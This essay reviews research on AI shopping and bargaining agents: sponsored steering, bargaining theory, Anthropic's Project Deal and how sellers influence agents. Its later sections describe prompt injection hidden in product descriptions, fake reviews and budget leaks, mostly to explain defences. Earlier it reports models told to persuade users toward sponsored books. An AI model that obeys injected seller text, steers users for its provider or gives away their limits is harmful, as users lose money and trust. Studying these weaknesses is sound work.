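Moving from search to chat did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books unless the model was instructed to persuade them. The models did this partly by praising the sponsored books, but criticizing the others seems to have worked better. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly.

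The harm to participants is harder to establish. Everyone could swap their book for a dollar, and those the models had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. The books were also free, so nobody paid twice the price. Participants in this experiment still made their own choices, whereas a provider whose agent books on its own wouldn't need to persuade the user at all.

### Amazon's shopping agents

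Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their main example of a provider with conflicting interests. In April 2025, Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that shoppers use within the Amazon app to buy products from other companies' websites when Amazon doesn't sell them. In May 2026, Amazon combined this with other features in "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertisers affect its recommendations.

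The rest of the brief's argument is that Amazon gains if shoppers stay in its app, if it can record what they buy from competitors, and if the agent favours companies that advertise with it. The brief gives no example of a purchase that the agent steered. "Buy for Me" also sends money to rival shops, which seems inconsistent with favouring Amazon's own products. The data may be worth more to Amazon, since each purchase could show it what its customers want that it doesn't yet stock.

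To show that an AI agent steers its users, we need to know what it would have chosen without a conflict of interest. Human estate agents allow such a comparison because they sometimes sell their own homes. In a 2008 study of sales around Chicago, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that estate agents' own homes sold for about 3.7 percent more than comparable clients' homes and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. This is consistent with their small percentage commission, which gives them little reason to hold out for a better offer on a client's home. The gap was larger where estate agents knew more about the market than their clients did.

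Alexa for Shopping never buys anything for itself, so its purchases for users can't be compared with its own. Amazon could make it ignore the company's commercial interests for a random set of requests and compare the results, but outsiders can't. They can send the same requests to another company's agent, although any differences might just reflect a better or worse model. The estate agents' 3.7 percent doesn't predict the effect for software either, because those agents lost their clients money by settling too early. A commission from one hotel is more like a kickback, since it rewards a particular choice.

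### Competition, reputation, subscriptions and disclosure

The threat of losing users to a rival may not stop a provider's agent from serving them badly, because users may not notice. The woman whom the agent sent to hotel B for $210 slept well and never learned about A, so she may well give the agent five stars. Salvi and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with chat than with search, even when the model was steering them. In the model of competing platforms in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), the benefits of competition depend partly on how hard it is for users to check what they get.

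Checking could become very cheap, though. A second company's agent might find A if she gave it the same request. Maier and colleagues expect comparison services to make such checks on a large scale, as they already do for air fares. This should work for a hotel room with a public price, but less well for a private deal or if both agents took commissions from the same hotels.

Reputation can protect people who never check anything, because one journalist or researcher can test an agent and publish the results. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and hardly changed in the search group. So exposure reduces trust somewhat, but most people who had kept their book still kept it. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that lawsuits are unlikely to expose steering,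 because users can't see it and it usually costs them little.

A subscription reduces the provider's need for commissions and can make each user more valuable to keep. In the hotel example, if the provider expected to earn $200 from the user instead of $100, the largest price difference at which it could profitably hide A would fall from $180 to $60. That is still three times the difference at which she starts to lose. A subscription doesn't stop a provider from also taking commissions, favouring its own products or reusing data. OpenAI already had paying subscribers when it began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Subscriptions also don't protect people who use the free version.

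The most common reply is that the provider will disclose its interests. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow at the campaigning group Open Markets Institute, asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when they don't. The second option assumes that people who know about a conflict can protect themselves. In Salvi and colleagues' study, 55.5 percent of participants chose a sponsored book even with a warning and labels, compared with 61.2 percent without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

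Labels are even less useful when the agent chooses. A user who reads "We may earn a commission on this booking" learns that there is a conflict of interest, but not that a hotel she would have preferred was $30 cheaper. She needs to see that hotel and its price. Maier and colleagues tested something close to this by having the user ask for a neutral table of every flight, and then for the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent across the open-weight models. Much of that drop probably came from asking for the cheapest flight, because that request alone cut the rate to 2.4 percent.

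The method also relied on both flights already being in the conversation, so the model could hardly leave one out. A real agent compiles its own list, and its table would look complete to the user even if it omitted hotel A. For disclosure to work, someone other than the provider would have to compare the list with a record of what the agent searched and rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure can solve the problem and propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies behind agents.

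## How two agents bargain and who gets the better terms

An agent that takes no commissions can still get its user a poor price if the agent on the other side bargains better. Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to $100. How they divide the $40 surplus depends on patience and skill.

### Patience and the price

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard theory of bargaining in 1982. One side proposes a price, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. They take turns until they agree, and both lose something by waiting. A number between 0 and 1, written δ (delta), measures each side's patience. For someone with a δ of 0.9, a gain of $10 in the next round is worth $9 now.

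If δ₁ is the patience of the side that proposes first and δ₂ is the patience of the other side, the first proposer's share of the surplus is

(1 − δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If the seller proposes first and has a patience of 0.9, and the buyer has a patience of 0.8, the seller's share is 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71 percent. That is $28.57 of the $40, which makes the price $88.57.

The buyer accepts because he would gain no more by refusing. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal and has to leave the seller $25.71, because the $28.57 she could get a round later is worth that much to her then. He would keep the other $14.29, but because he has to wait a round for it, it is worth only $11.43 to him today, exactly what he gains by paying $88.57 now. The general formula comes from the same reasoning. If *x* is the seller's share when she proposes and *y* is the buyer's share when he does, each leaves the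 other just enough to accept, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Solving the two equations for *x* gives the formula.

| Seller's patience | Buyer's patience | Price if seller proposes first | Price if buyer proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $88.57 | $85.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | $74.29 | $71.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $81.05 | $78.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | $80.10 | $79.90 |

Swapping the two sides' patience changes the price by more than $14, while going first gains a side less than $3. Going first matters even less for software agents because they can exchange offers within seconds. Neither side loses much between rounds, so both values of δ are close to 1. The more patient side still gets better terms. If 0.9 and 0.8 are the values of δ for a whole day's wait, and the agents make an offer every second, the price ends up near $87.17 whoever starts.

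This gives one reason to expect an agent to help its user. Shahidi and colleagues pointed out that people settle early because their time is short, which makes them impatient in Rubinstein's terms. If an agent that haggles in the background raises the buyer's patience from 0.8 to 0.9, matching the seller's, the price falls from $88.57 to $81.05, saving him $7.52.

However, the theory leaves out skill. In it, each side knows the other's limit and patience, so both can work out the terms and agree at once. Real bargainers have to guess these, and agents can differ in how well they guess, choose an opening price and decide when to hold out. Only experiments can show how much these differences affect the terms they get.

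### Project Deal

Project Deal, which Anthropic published in April 2026, is the most realistic of these experiments because people ended up exchanging things they owned. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let agents buy and sell for them, with a budget of $100 each. The agents interviewed their users, then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack. They did not ask users for approval, and users could not step in.

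Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. (The man who received the snowboard already owned the same one.)

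Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare what different agents got for the same item. Opus sellers got $2.68 more per item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down.

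The differences are 12 to 13 percent of the average price in the experiment, which was $20.05. They are more than a fifth of the median price, $12, but the average is the better comparison because the differences are themselves averages. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is larger, but it doesn't account for differences in the goods sold. Even the estimates that do account for the goods may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, because the agents chose whom to deal with, and Opus may have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

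People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. But an Opus agent was only about 7 percentage points more likely to sell any given item, a difference that could be due to chance. Aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on whether items sold or how much buyers paid. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

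Some press coverage exaggerated these results. TechWyse's *Anthropic's Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers* claims in its full headline that stronger models "won every time", and in its text that the quality of the model entirely determined the financial results. But the price differences are averages, so Haiku may have done as well or better in many deals. The participants' asking prices also affected what their goods sold for.

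Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to get them another. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the results more than the instructions did. (Anthropic sells both its large and its small models, so it benefits if people believe that a better model pays for itself.) Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat with a user, agents were right 61 percent of the time about which of two books the user would prefer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For something like a book, where taste matters more than price, ten more minutes of conversation might help more than a better model.

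### Whether users notice a worse agent

The agent quality gap is the difference in results between users that arises when one has a more capable agent than another. It would do less harm if users with weaker agents could tell, since they could then switch. According to the full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the losers don't even notice, and Project Deal gives some support to this.

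Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants then ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Twenty-eight participants had been represented by Opus in one of the mixed markets and by Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them ranked their Opus results higher, and eleven ranked their Haiku results higher.

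A split of 17 to 11 is quite likely even if people choose at random. But it leans the way we would expect if people could tell, and with only 28 participants, the split had to reach 20 to 8 to pass the usual statistical test. Project Deal therefore leaves open whether people notice a worse agent. The rankings also covered everything a person had bought and sold, so someone may sensibly prefer the market in which she paid $3 too much for a lamp she loves.

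These participants were also unusually well placed to notice a worse deal, because Anthropic showed them all four outcomes. Outside an experiment, the owner of the folding bicycle would sell it only once. She would get $38, which seems reasonable for a broken bicycle. She couldn't find out that another agent would have got $65, because she couldn't sell the bicycle again and there is no public price to check.

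### Losses and overspending with older models

Before Project Deal, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had also found, in *The Automated but Risky Game*, that weaker agents lose money. They had agents haggle over real products, including phones, cars and houses, in simulated negotiations. Both agents saw the retail price. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated, and the buyer's agent had a budget that ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. Each of the nine models played both buyer and seller.

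When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the study, represented both sides, the buyer got about 6 percent off the retail price. Replacing the buyer's model with a weaker one raised the price by 1 to 2 percent, while replacing the seller's lowered it by 7 to 14 percent. The latter figure is the fall in the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues call it a loss of profit. Because the seller still has to cover the wholesale cost, its profit would fall by a larger percentage.

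Buyers in this study lost a much smaller percentage by having a weak agent than buyers in Project Deal did. One likely reason is that a published retail price gave both agents a starting point, whereas a used bicycle with a broken latch has no published price. Still, 2 percent of the average price was almost $30,000, because the comparison included property and the average was about $1.4 million.

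Some agents also spent more than their users' budgets allowed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, did so in about 12 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in about 6 percent and the other seven models in less than 5 percent. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, and those users would have been better off if the agent had walked away. Weak agents acting for sellers sometimes sold below cost when the buyer had little to spend.

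When users had generous budgets, their agents settled too soon. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets that produced the best and worst discounts. Part of this gap may exist because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only make a deal below it. But the agents had instructions to get the lowest price they could, and some with money to spare paid more than the retail price, usually after telling the seller their budget.

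All nine models are now old, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026. A capped payment card would also have stopped every over-budget purchase, but it can't stop an agent from paying $95 for a bicycle it could have bought for $80.

### Newer models and the choice of provider

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of stock and the total price, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. This is a business deal rather than a consumer one, but economists have worked out what perfectly rational bargainers would do in it, so Liang and Xu could measure how far the agents fell short.

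The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and, leaving aside the cost of delay, captured 95.4 percent of the surplus possible under the best contract. But they took about three rounds on average, whereas rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. Under the costs of delay that the experiment assumed, the extra rounds wasted between 21 and 34 percent of the possible surplus. Those costs are high for software that makes an offer in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test. Delay matters more if an agent has to wait for a person to reply.

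In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side. Mid-range models did so in 0.6 percent, and the best models never did. Agents still accept deals they should refuse, but now mostly when they run on the cheapest models. Liang and Xu recommend that ordinary software check every contract for a loss before the agent can accept it.

The split of the surplus depended a lot on which company had made the model. When the same model represented both sides, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' models, Alibaba's best model got only 27 percent as a seller, although it was highly capable. Google's best model got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller.

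More capable models did get a larger share when both models came from the same company. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Project Deal also compared two models from one company, so it could not show that a capable model from another company might do badly on one side of a deal. Liang and Xu note that standard capability tests don't measure this, so users choosing an agent can't easily find it out either.

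The format of the conversation can also affect the price. When Liang and Xu had the agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent with GPT-5-mini, but the change favoured sellers with Google's mid-range and best models. A marketplace that made agents bargain through a form instead of a chat might therefore unintentionally help buyers or sellers.

### Telling an agent to be patient

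Patience had the strongest influence on the split in Liang and Xu's experiment, as Rubinstein's theory would predict. The prompts told the agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these figures accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. That percentage depends partly on how widely the researchers varied patience relative to other factors. Still, the finding matters for users because an agent can be more or less patient than its user.

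Say the buyer needs the bicycle by Saturday to get to a new job. If he haggled for himself, his hurry would probably show, but he can tell his agent to bargain as though he had all month. Liang and Xu distinguish economic patience, which is how much the person actually loses by waiting, from strategic patience, which is the figure the person gives the agent. The two are hard to separate when a human does the bargaining.

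This works less well if the seller doesn't believe the buyer is patient. In the experiment, each agent was told how patient the other side was and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a real seller's agent would have only the buyer's word. The seller can do the same. If both agents bargain with a patience of 0.99, the price comes to about $80 and neither side gains an advantage. The negotiation may also drag on, and if it lasts until Sunday, the buyer will have no bicycle.

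This one setting had a large effect, yet Project Deal found no benefit from aggressive instructions. The likely explanation is that "negotiate hard" mostly changes an agent's tone, while a cost of delay or an asking price changes which offers it will accept. Asking prices did matter in Project Deal. So did the prompts in Imas and colleagues' car experiment, which went well beyond tone. A user who wants a better price would probably gain more from working out how long she can wait and at what price she would walk away than from telling the agent to be tough.

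### Warmth and dominance

Tone does make some difference, though, and the best evidence comes from an international competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so any differences came from the prompts. Each agent negotiated against all the others, in about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, they haggled over the price of a chair. The other two scenarios, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so each side could give way on what mattered less to it.

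Another model scored every prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitive tactics. Warm agents reached deals more often, but in negotiations that ended in a deal, they got less and dominant agents got more. In scenarios with several issues, dominant agents did this partly at the expense of the total value the two sides created.

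Whether a user should want a warm agent therefore depends on what she loses if there is no deal. In a made-up example, a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 percent of its negotiations and gets 45 percent of a $40 surplus, while a dominant one reaches a deal in 60 percent and gets 60 percent of the surplus. The warm agent gains its user an average of $16.20 per attempt, and the dominant one $14.40. If twenty similar bicycles are for sale, though, she loses almost nothing if a negotiation fails, because the dominant agent can try the next seller. If she badly wants a particular flat, she would be better off with the warm agent.

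A later abstract of *Advancing AI Negotiations* is more favourable to warmth, linking it to better results on all the main measures. It also reports that long conversations tended to end without a deal. The two versions can both be right if the later measures count a failed negotiation as a poor result, because warm agents' advantage in the first version came from avoiding failures. The later version covers more negotiations (over 180,000, according to Liang and Xu), and MIT Sloan reports that the paper has appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

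A good prompt can avoid much of the trade-off. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to prepare before bargaining by listing its goals, setting a walk-away price and considering what the other side might want. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and claimed more value than about 93 percent of the agents, and the agents it dealt with rated the experience among the best in the competition. A provider could write such instructions once and give them to every user.

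### What the gap is worth outside experiments

The gap in Project Deal was about $2.50 per item. Someone who paid $80 a month more for a better agent would need 32 deals a month to break even, and few people make that many. Most shops don't haggle. The gap matters for used cars, rents, phone bills, salaries and homes, where the sums are larger and prices are often negotiable. A 2% difference on a $25,000 car is $500. But none of the experiments here had agents negotiate over people's own cars or homes, and people may supervise an agent much more closely with that much money involved.

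Another objection is that the people in Project Deal were volunteers from an AI company, trading with their colleagues. This doesn't undermine the comparison between Opus and Haiku, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. But it does make the participants' enthusiasm less informative, including the finding that 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. It may also have made the price gap smaller than it would be elsewhere. One participant said he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice rather than as a haggler, a concern that a car dealer is unlikely to share. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive.

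The gap might also close as models improve, but sellers can upgrade too, and how a surplus is divided depends on how each side's agent compares with the other's. Liang and Xu's better models had almost stopped accepting deals that lost money, and Hua, Huang and colleagues trained a small model to bargain about as well as GPT-5.2, so good bargaining could become widely available. However, the differences between companies in Liang and Xu's study also appeared among the companies' best models. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who bargain through a small model on their phone against a large merchant with a powerful model in a data centre. Both models will improve every year, but none of these studies follows the gap over time.

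Bargaining between people is also unequal, which is the best argument for not worrying too much. Project Deal had no group that haggled without agents, so it doesn't show whether the people with Haiku did worse than they would have done alone. The owner of the bicycle might have happily accepted $20, or she might have left it in the garage. If so, a weak agent made her better off, though a strong one would have helped her more. People who find haggling embarrassing have more to gain from an agent than people who enjoy it.

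This argument needs evidence about how unequally people bargain for themselves. HCAMag's *Why people prefer negotiating with women, according to research* describes a study of more than 2,000 negotiations, led by Charlotte Townsend of Cornell University. *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* (Dolan, 2026), which appears to cover the same study, reports that women got the same financial results as men and left the other side more satisfied. That leaves out differences in wealth, experience and confidence, which may matter more. But it suggests that we shouldn't credit agents with fixing inequalities in bargaining that we have only assumed exist. Agents also did not make the results more equal in Imas and colleagues' car experiment.

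Much will depend on who gets the better agents. If car dealers and landlords have the best ones and occasional buyers have whatever is free, agents will add to the advantage professionals already have. Among users of the same product, those who pay don't necessarily have better agents yet. If a free user and a paying user haggled over a bicycle through Muse, for example, both would apparently have the same agent.

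## How the other side can influence an agent

Two people with the same agent can pay different prices if one deals with a seller who knows the agent's weaknesses. The seller may find out how much the user would pay, write text that changes what the agent does, or make sure the agent sees the seller's offer first.

### Giving away the user's limit

In the bicycle example, the seller would accept $60, the buyer would pay up to $100, and two equally patient agents would settle at about $80. If the seller learns the buyer's limit, she can ask for $98 and refuse to go lower. The buyer would still gain $2, so his agent accepts. The disclosure has cost him $18, and his share of the $40 surplus has fallen from a half to a twentieth.

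The buyer is harmed because only the seller knows the other side's limit. In Rubinstein's theory, both sides know both limits, so the buyer can tell that a seller who insists on $98 is bluffing. Here, the buyer's agent can't tell whether $98 is the lowest price she would accept.

Sometimes an agent reveals its user's spending limit. Anthropic's transcript from Project Deal shows that the agent that bought the broken folding bicycle for $65 had advertised that it had "up to $100" to spend. The disclosure may not have cost its user anything, since every participant had a $100 budget and the seller's agent opened at only about $75. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers' agents not to reveal the budget "unless necessary", which left the model to judge when it was necessary.

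Revealing a user's urgency can help the seller as much as revealing what the user would pay. If an agent mentions that its user needs a bicycle by Saturday, the seller has a reason to hold out for a higher price until Friday.

An agent can also reveal private information about its user without mentioning a budget or deadline. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that the other side sees every offer, the size of each concession and how quickly the agent replies. Suppose a buyer's agent offers $40, then $70, then $85. The raises are $30 and then $15. If they keep halving, the remaining raises will total another $15, so the offers will approach $100. Real agents are less regular, but developers already test them on making such inferences. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, instructs the buyer's agent to infer the other side's hidden characteristics from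 its prices and language.

A seller's agent can also test buyers to uncover the limits that their low opening bids hide. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained seller's agent immediately pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never found out that another buyer had $40.11. After training, the agent quoted the list price of $34.99 to each buyer in turn and watched how they responded.

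### Text that changes what the agent does

A language model receives its user's instructions and the seller's messages as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably separate them. A seller can use this to persuade the agent with true or false claims. She can also try prompt injection, which means disguising text as an instruction so that the agent obeys it. The text may be in a product description that the user never reads.

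Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested both methods in a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The researchers invented all the customers, restaurants and contractors, up to 100 customers and 300 businesses at a time. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The score for a purchase was

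utility = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. Value was twice the average price of the items. If a customer's dishes cost $15 on average, the customer would gain $15 from buying the right meal at that price, but lose $15 if the customer required parking and the restaurant had none.

Some businesses' descriptions then included fake credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors or injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although with the strongest injection the manipulative restaurant received an average of 1.6 of 3 possible payments from Gemini's agents. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. Injections often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and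 fake credentials and reviews also worked on the two small models.

Sellers can influence an agent without lying. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop in which an agent chose one of eight products from a page. They had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 points. That may not have made the purchases worse, since the new description could have been more informative, and the experiment had no measure of which cover was best.

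The first offer in a negotiation affects the final price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents haggling over a camera generally settled on a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. The average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. A provider can easily secure this advantage by having its agent name a price before asking for the seller's.

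### Early offers and prominent places

In the simulated market, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, though it was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions, even though Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate with text.

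Taking the first offer does the user no harm when all three offers are equally good, but it does when a worse business answers sooner. Another of the market's experiments suggests that this happens. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept a poor early proposal. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

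Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of a product's place on the page. They randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels of products in eight categories, then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and multiplying its price by *k* subtracted 1.623 × ln *k*. The two effects cancel out when

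ln *k* = 1.224 ÷ 1.623, so *k* ≈ 2.13

The agent is about as likely to choose a product priced at $21 in the top row as the same product priced at $10 in the bottom row. The table gives the corresponding estimates for all three models, with the top-row percentages calculated from the study's coefficients.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise that a top-row place offsets | 113% | 91% | 17% |
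| Price rise that an "Overall Pick" label offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Chance of purchase with an "Overall Pick" label, if 10% without | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of purchase with a "Sponsored" label, if 10% without | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances, whereas in CAVEAT, sponsored slots strongly increased purchases. Both results can hold because an ad gives a product a prominent place as well as the label, and the place can help far more than the label hurts. The shop decides which product gets the "Overall Pick" label, so an agent that trusts the label is partly relying on the shop's judgement.

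GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column in Allouah and colleagues' shop, but in the simulated market it chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, whatever their order in the search results. The results probably differed because agents in the market messaged businesses before choosing, so the order of replies mattered more than the order of the list.

### What has changed in newer models

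All of these models are now at least a year old. A later poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports the same pattern. A product's position still affects its chances of being chosen, and the effect differs between models. A "Sponsored" label still lowers those chances, and the shop's own endorsement still raises them.

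The clearest sign of improvement comes from Wadi and Ma, who compared five models with data on human shoppers across 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a listing's low rank had less effect on whether they inspected it. But unlike people, they tended to overlook the middle of the list. More reasoning reduced this tendency in every model that had it, and also weakened the effect of position on the final choice. A provider can therefore reduce the problem by paying for more computing time.

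Other recent work suggests that the bias towards early options persists. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more a seller could charge by using particular marketing phrases, and reports a strong preference for whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, checks each model for order effects and measures its preferences only if it passes.

A newer model may also have a different bias rather than a smaller one. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller who had learned to exploit the old version would have had to start again, as would anyone who had built a defence against it.

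### Defences

The best protection for a price limit is to keep it out of the part of the system that talks to the seller. A separate program could hold the $100 limit, receive each of the seller's offers as a number, and decide on the next bid. It would pass only that bid, say $72, to the language model that writes the messages. The seller could not extract the limit by questioning the model, because the model would never have it. TERMS-Bench instead gives the limit to the model that writes the messages and tells it to keep the number secret. Training like that of Huang and colleagues makes leaks rarer, but the trained model still has the limit. None of these studies measures how much money separating the two would save a buyer.

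Separation doesn't stop a seller from working out the buyer's limit from the bids. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* proposes adding randomness to the agent's behaviour, so that buyers with slightly different limits would produce almost the same range of offers. The formal version of this guarantee is called differential privacy. In the paper's experiments, this cut the accuracy of an opponent's guesses by 43 to 50 percent, though an opponent would still sometimes guess right. The user's results were no worse, and 90.4 percent of negotiations succeeded.

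A marketplace could also replace free text with structured offers, in which each side fills in fields for the price, quantity and delivery date. This would prevent flattery, false urgency and hidden instructions, as long as no field accepts free text. Some biases would remain, though. When Allouah and colleagues gave agents a plain data list instead of a web page, position and labels still affected their choices, and telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Liang and Xu also found that the main patterns in their negotiations persisted when agents could exchange only structured offers. Forms also limit what agents can discuss, so a customer's agent can't ask about parking if the form has no field for it.

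To stop an agent from taking the first offer, ordinary software could block payment until three sellers have replied or an hour has passed. It could then remove offers that don't meet the user's requirements and shuffle the rest before passing them to the model. Shuffling removes the advantage of replying first, though it doesn't improve the model's judgment. The minimum number of replies should probably be small, because some agents coped badly with 100 search results. The rule also needs an exception for urgent bookings, such as a cancelled table that another diner may book within a minute.

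The last chance to catch a mistake is just before the agent commits. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), the shopping agent is told to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless it must. A second, cheaper model sees only the user's stated concern and the product information. If it finds that the information doesn't sufficiently address the concern, the software only lets the agent ask the user for confirmation. This keeps the pressure to finish the task out of the decision about whether to buy. But the second model still reads information that the seller may have written, so the same false claim could mislead both models.

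Neither this check nor a spending cap would catch the $98 bicycle, because it is the right product at a price within the limit. To catch it, the software would have to compare the price with outside data, such as recent sale prices of similar bicycles.

### Which users are most exposed

The small open-weight models were easier to manipulate than most of the larger ones, and models that reasoned less were more sensitive to position. This is direct evidence only about models, but it is reasonable to infer that people with cheap agents, or agents that run on a phone, face more risk. Size is an unreliable guide, however, since GPT-4o wasn't small and was still vulnerable.

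How much a user can lose if the other side learns his limit also depends on how high the limit is. If a seller learns that a buyer would pay at most $65 for the bicycle, she can raise the price only to $65, so he has little to lose. A buyer with a limit of $100 can lose much more. People with high limits aren't necessarily rich. Someone may be willing to pay $100 because he will lose his new job without a bicycle, and someone in pain may accept almost any price for an earlier appointment. If their agents reveal this, the people in greatest need may pay the most, though none of these experiments tested that on real users.

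Occasional buyers probably face more risk than professionals, though this is also an inference. A car dealer can try hundreds of messages on a popular agent and keep the ones that work, while a buyer sees one conversation at most. Because millions of people use the same few agents, a dealer who finds a weakness with one customer may be able to exploit it with the next.

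## How agents change the competition for scarce places

When an agent gets its user a scarce place, somebody else goes without. The important questions are then who gets the places and how much everyone spends trying to get one.

### Speed and constant checking

Most restaurants and many public services give scarce places to whoever asks first. When a restaurant releases a month of tables at noon, the quickest people get them. When someone cancels at two in the morning, the table goes to whoever is looking at the page. People aren't good at acting that fast or keeping watch that long. A diner can refresh a page every few seconds, but it takes up her time, and she has to stop when she goes to work or to bed. An agent can check a thousand more times at almost no extra cost.

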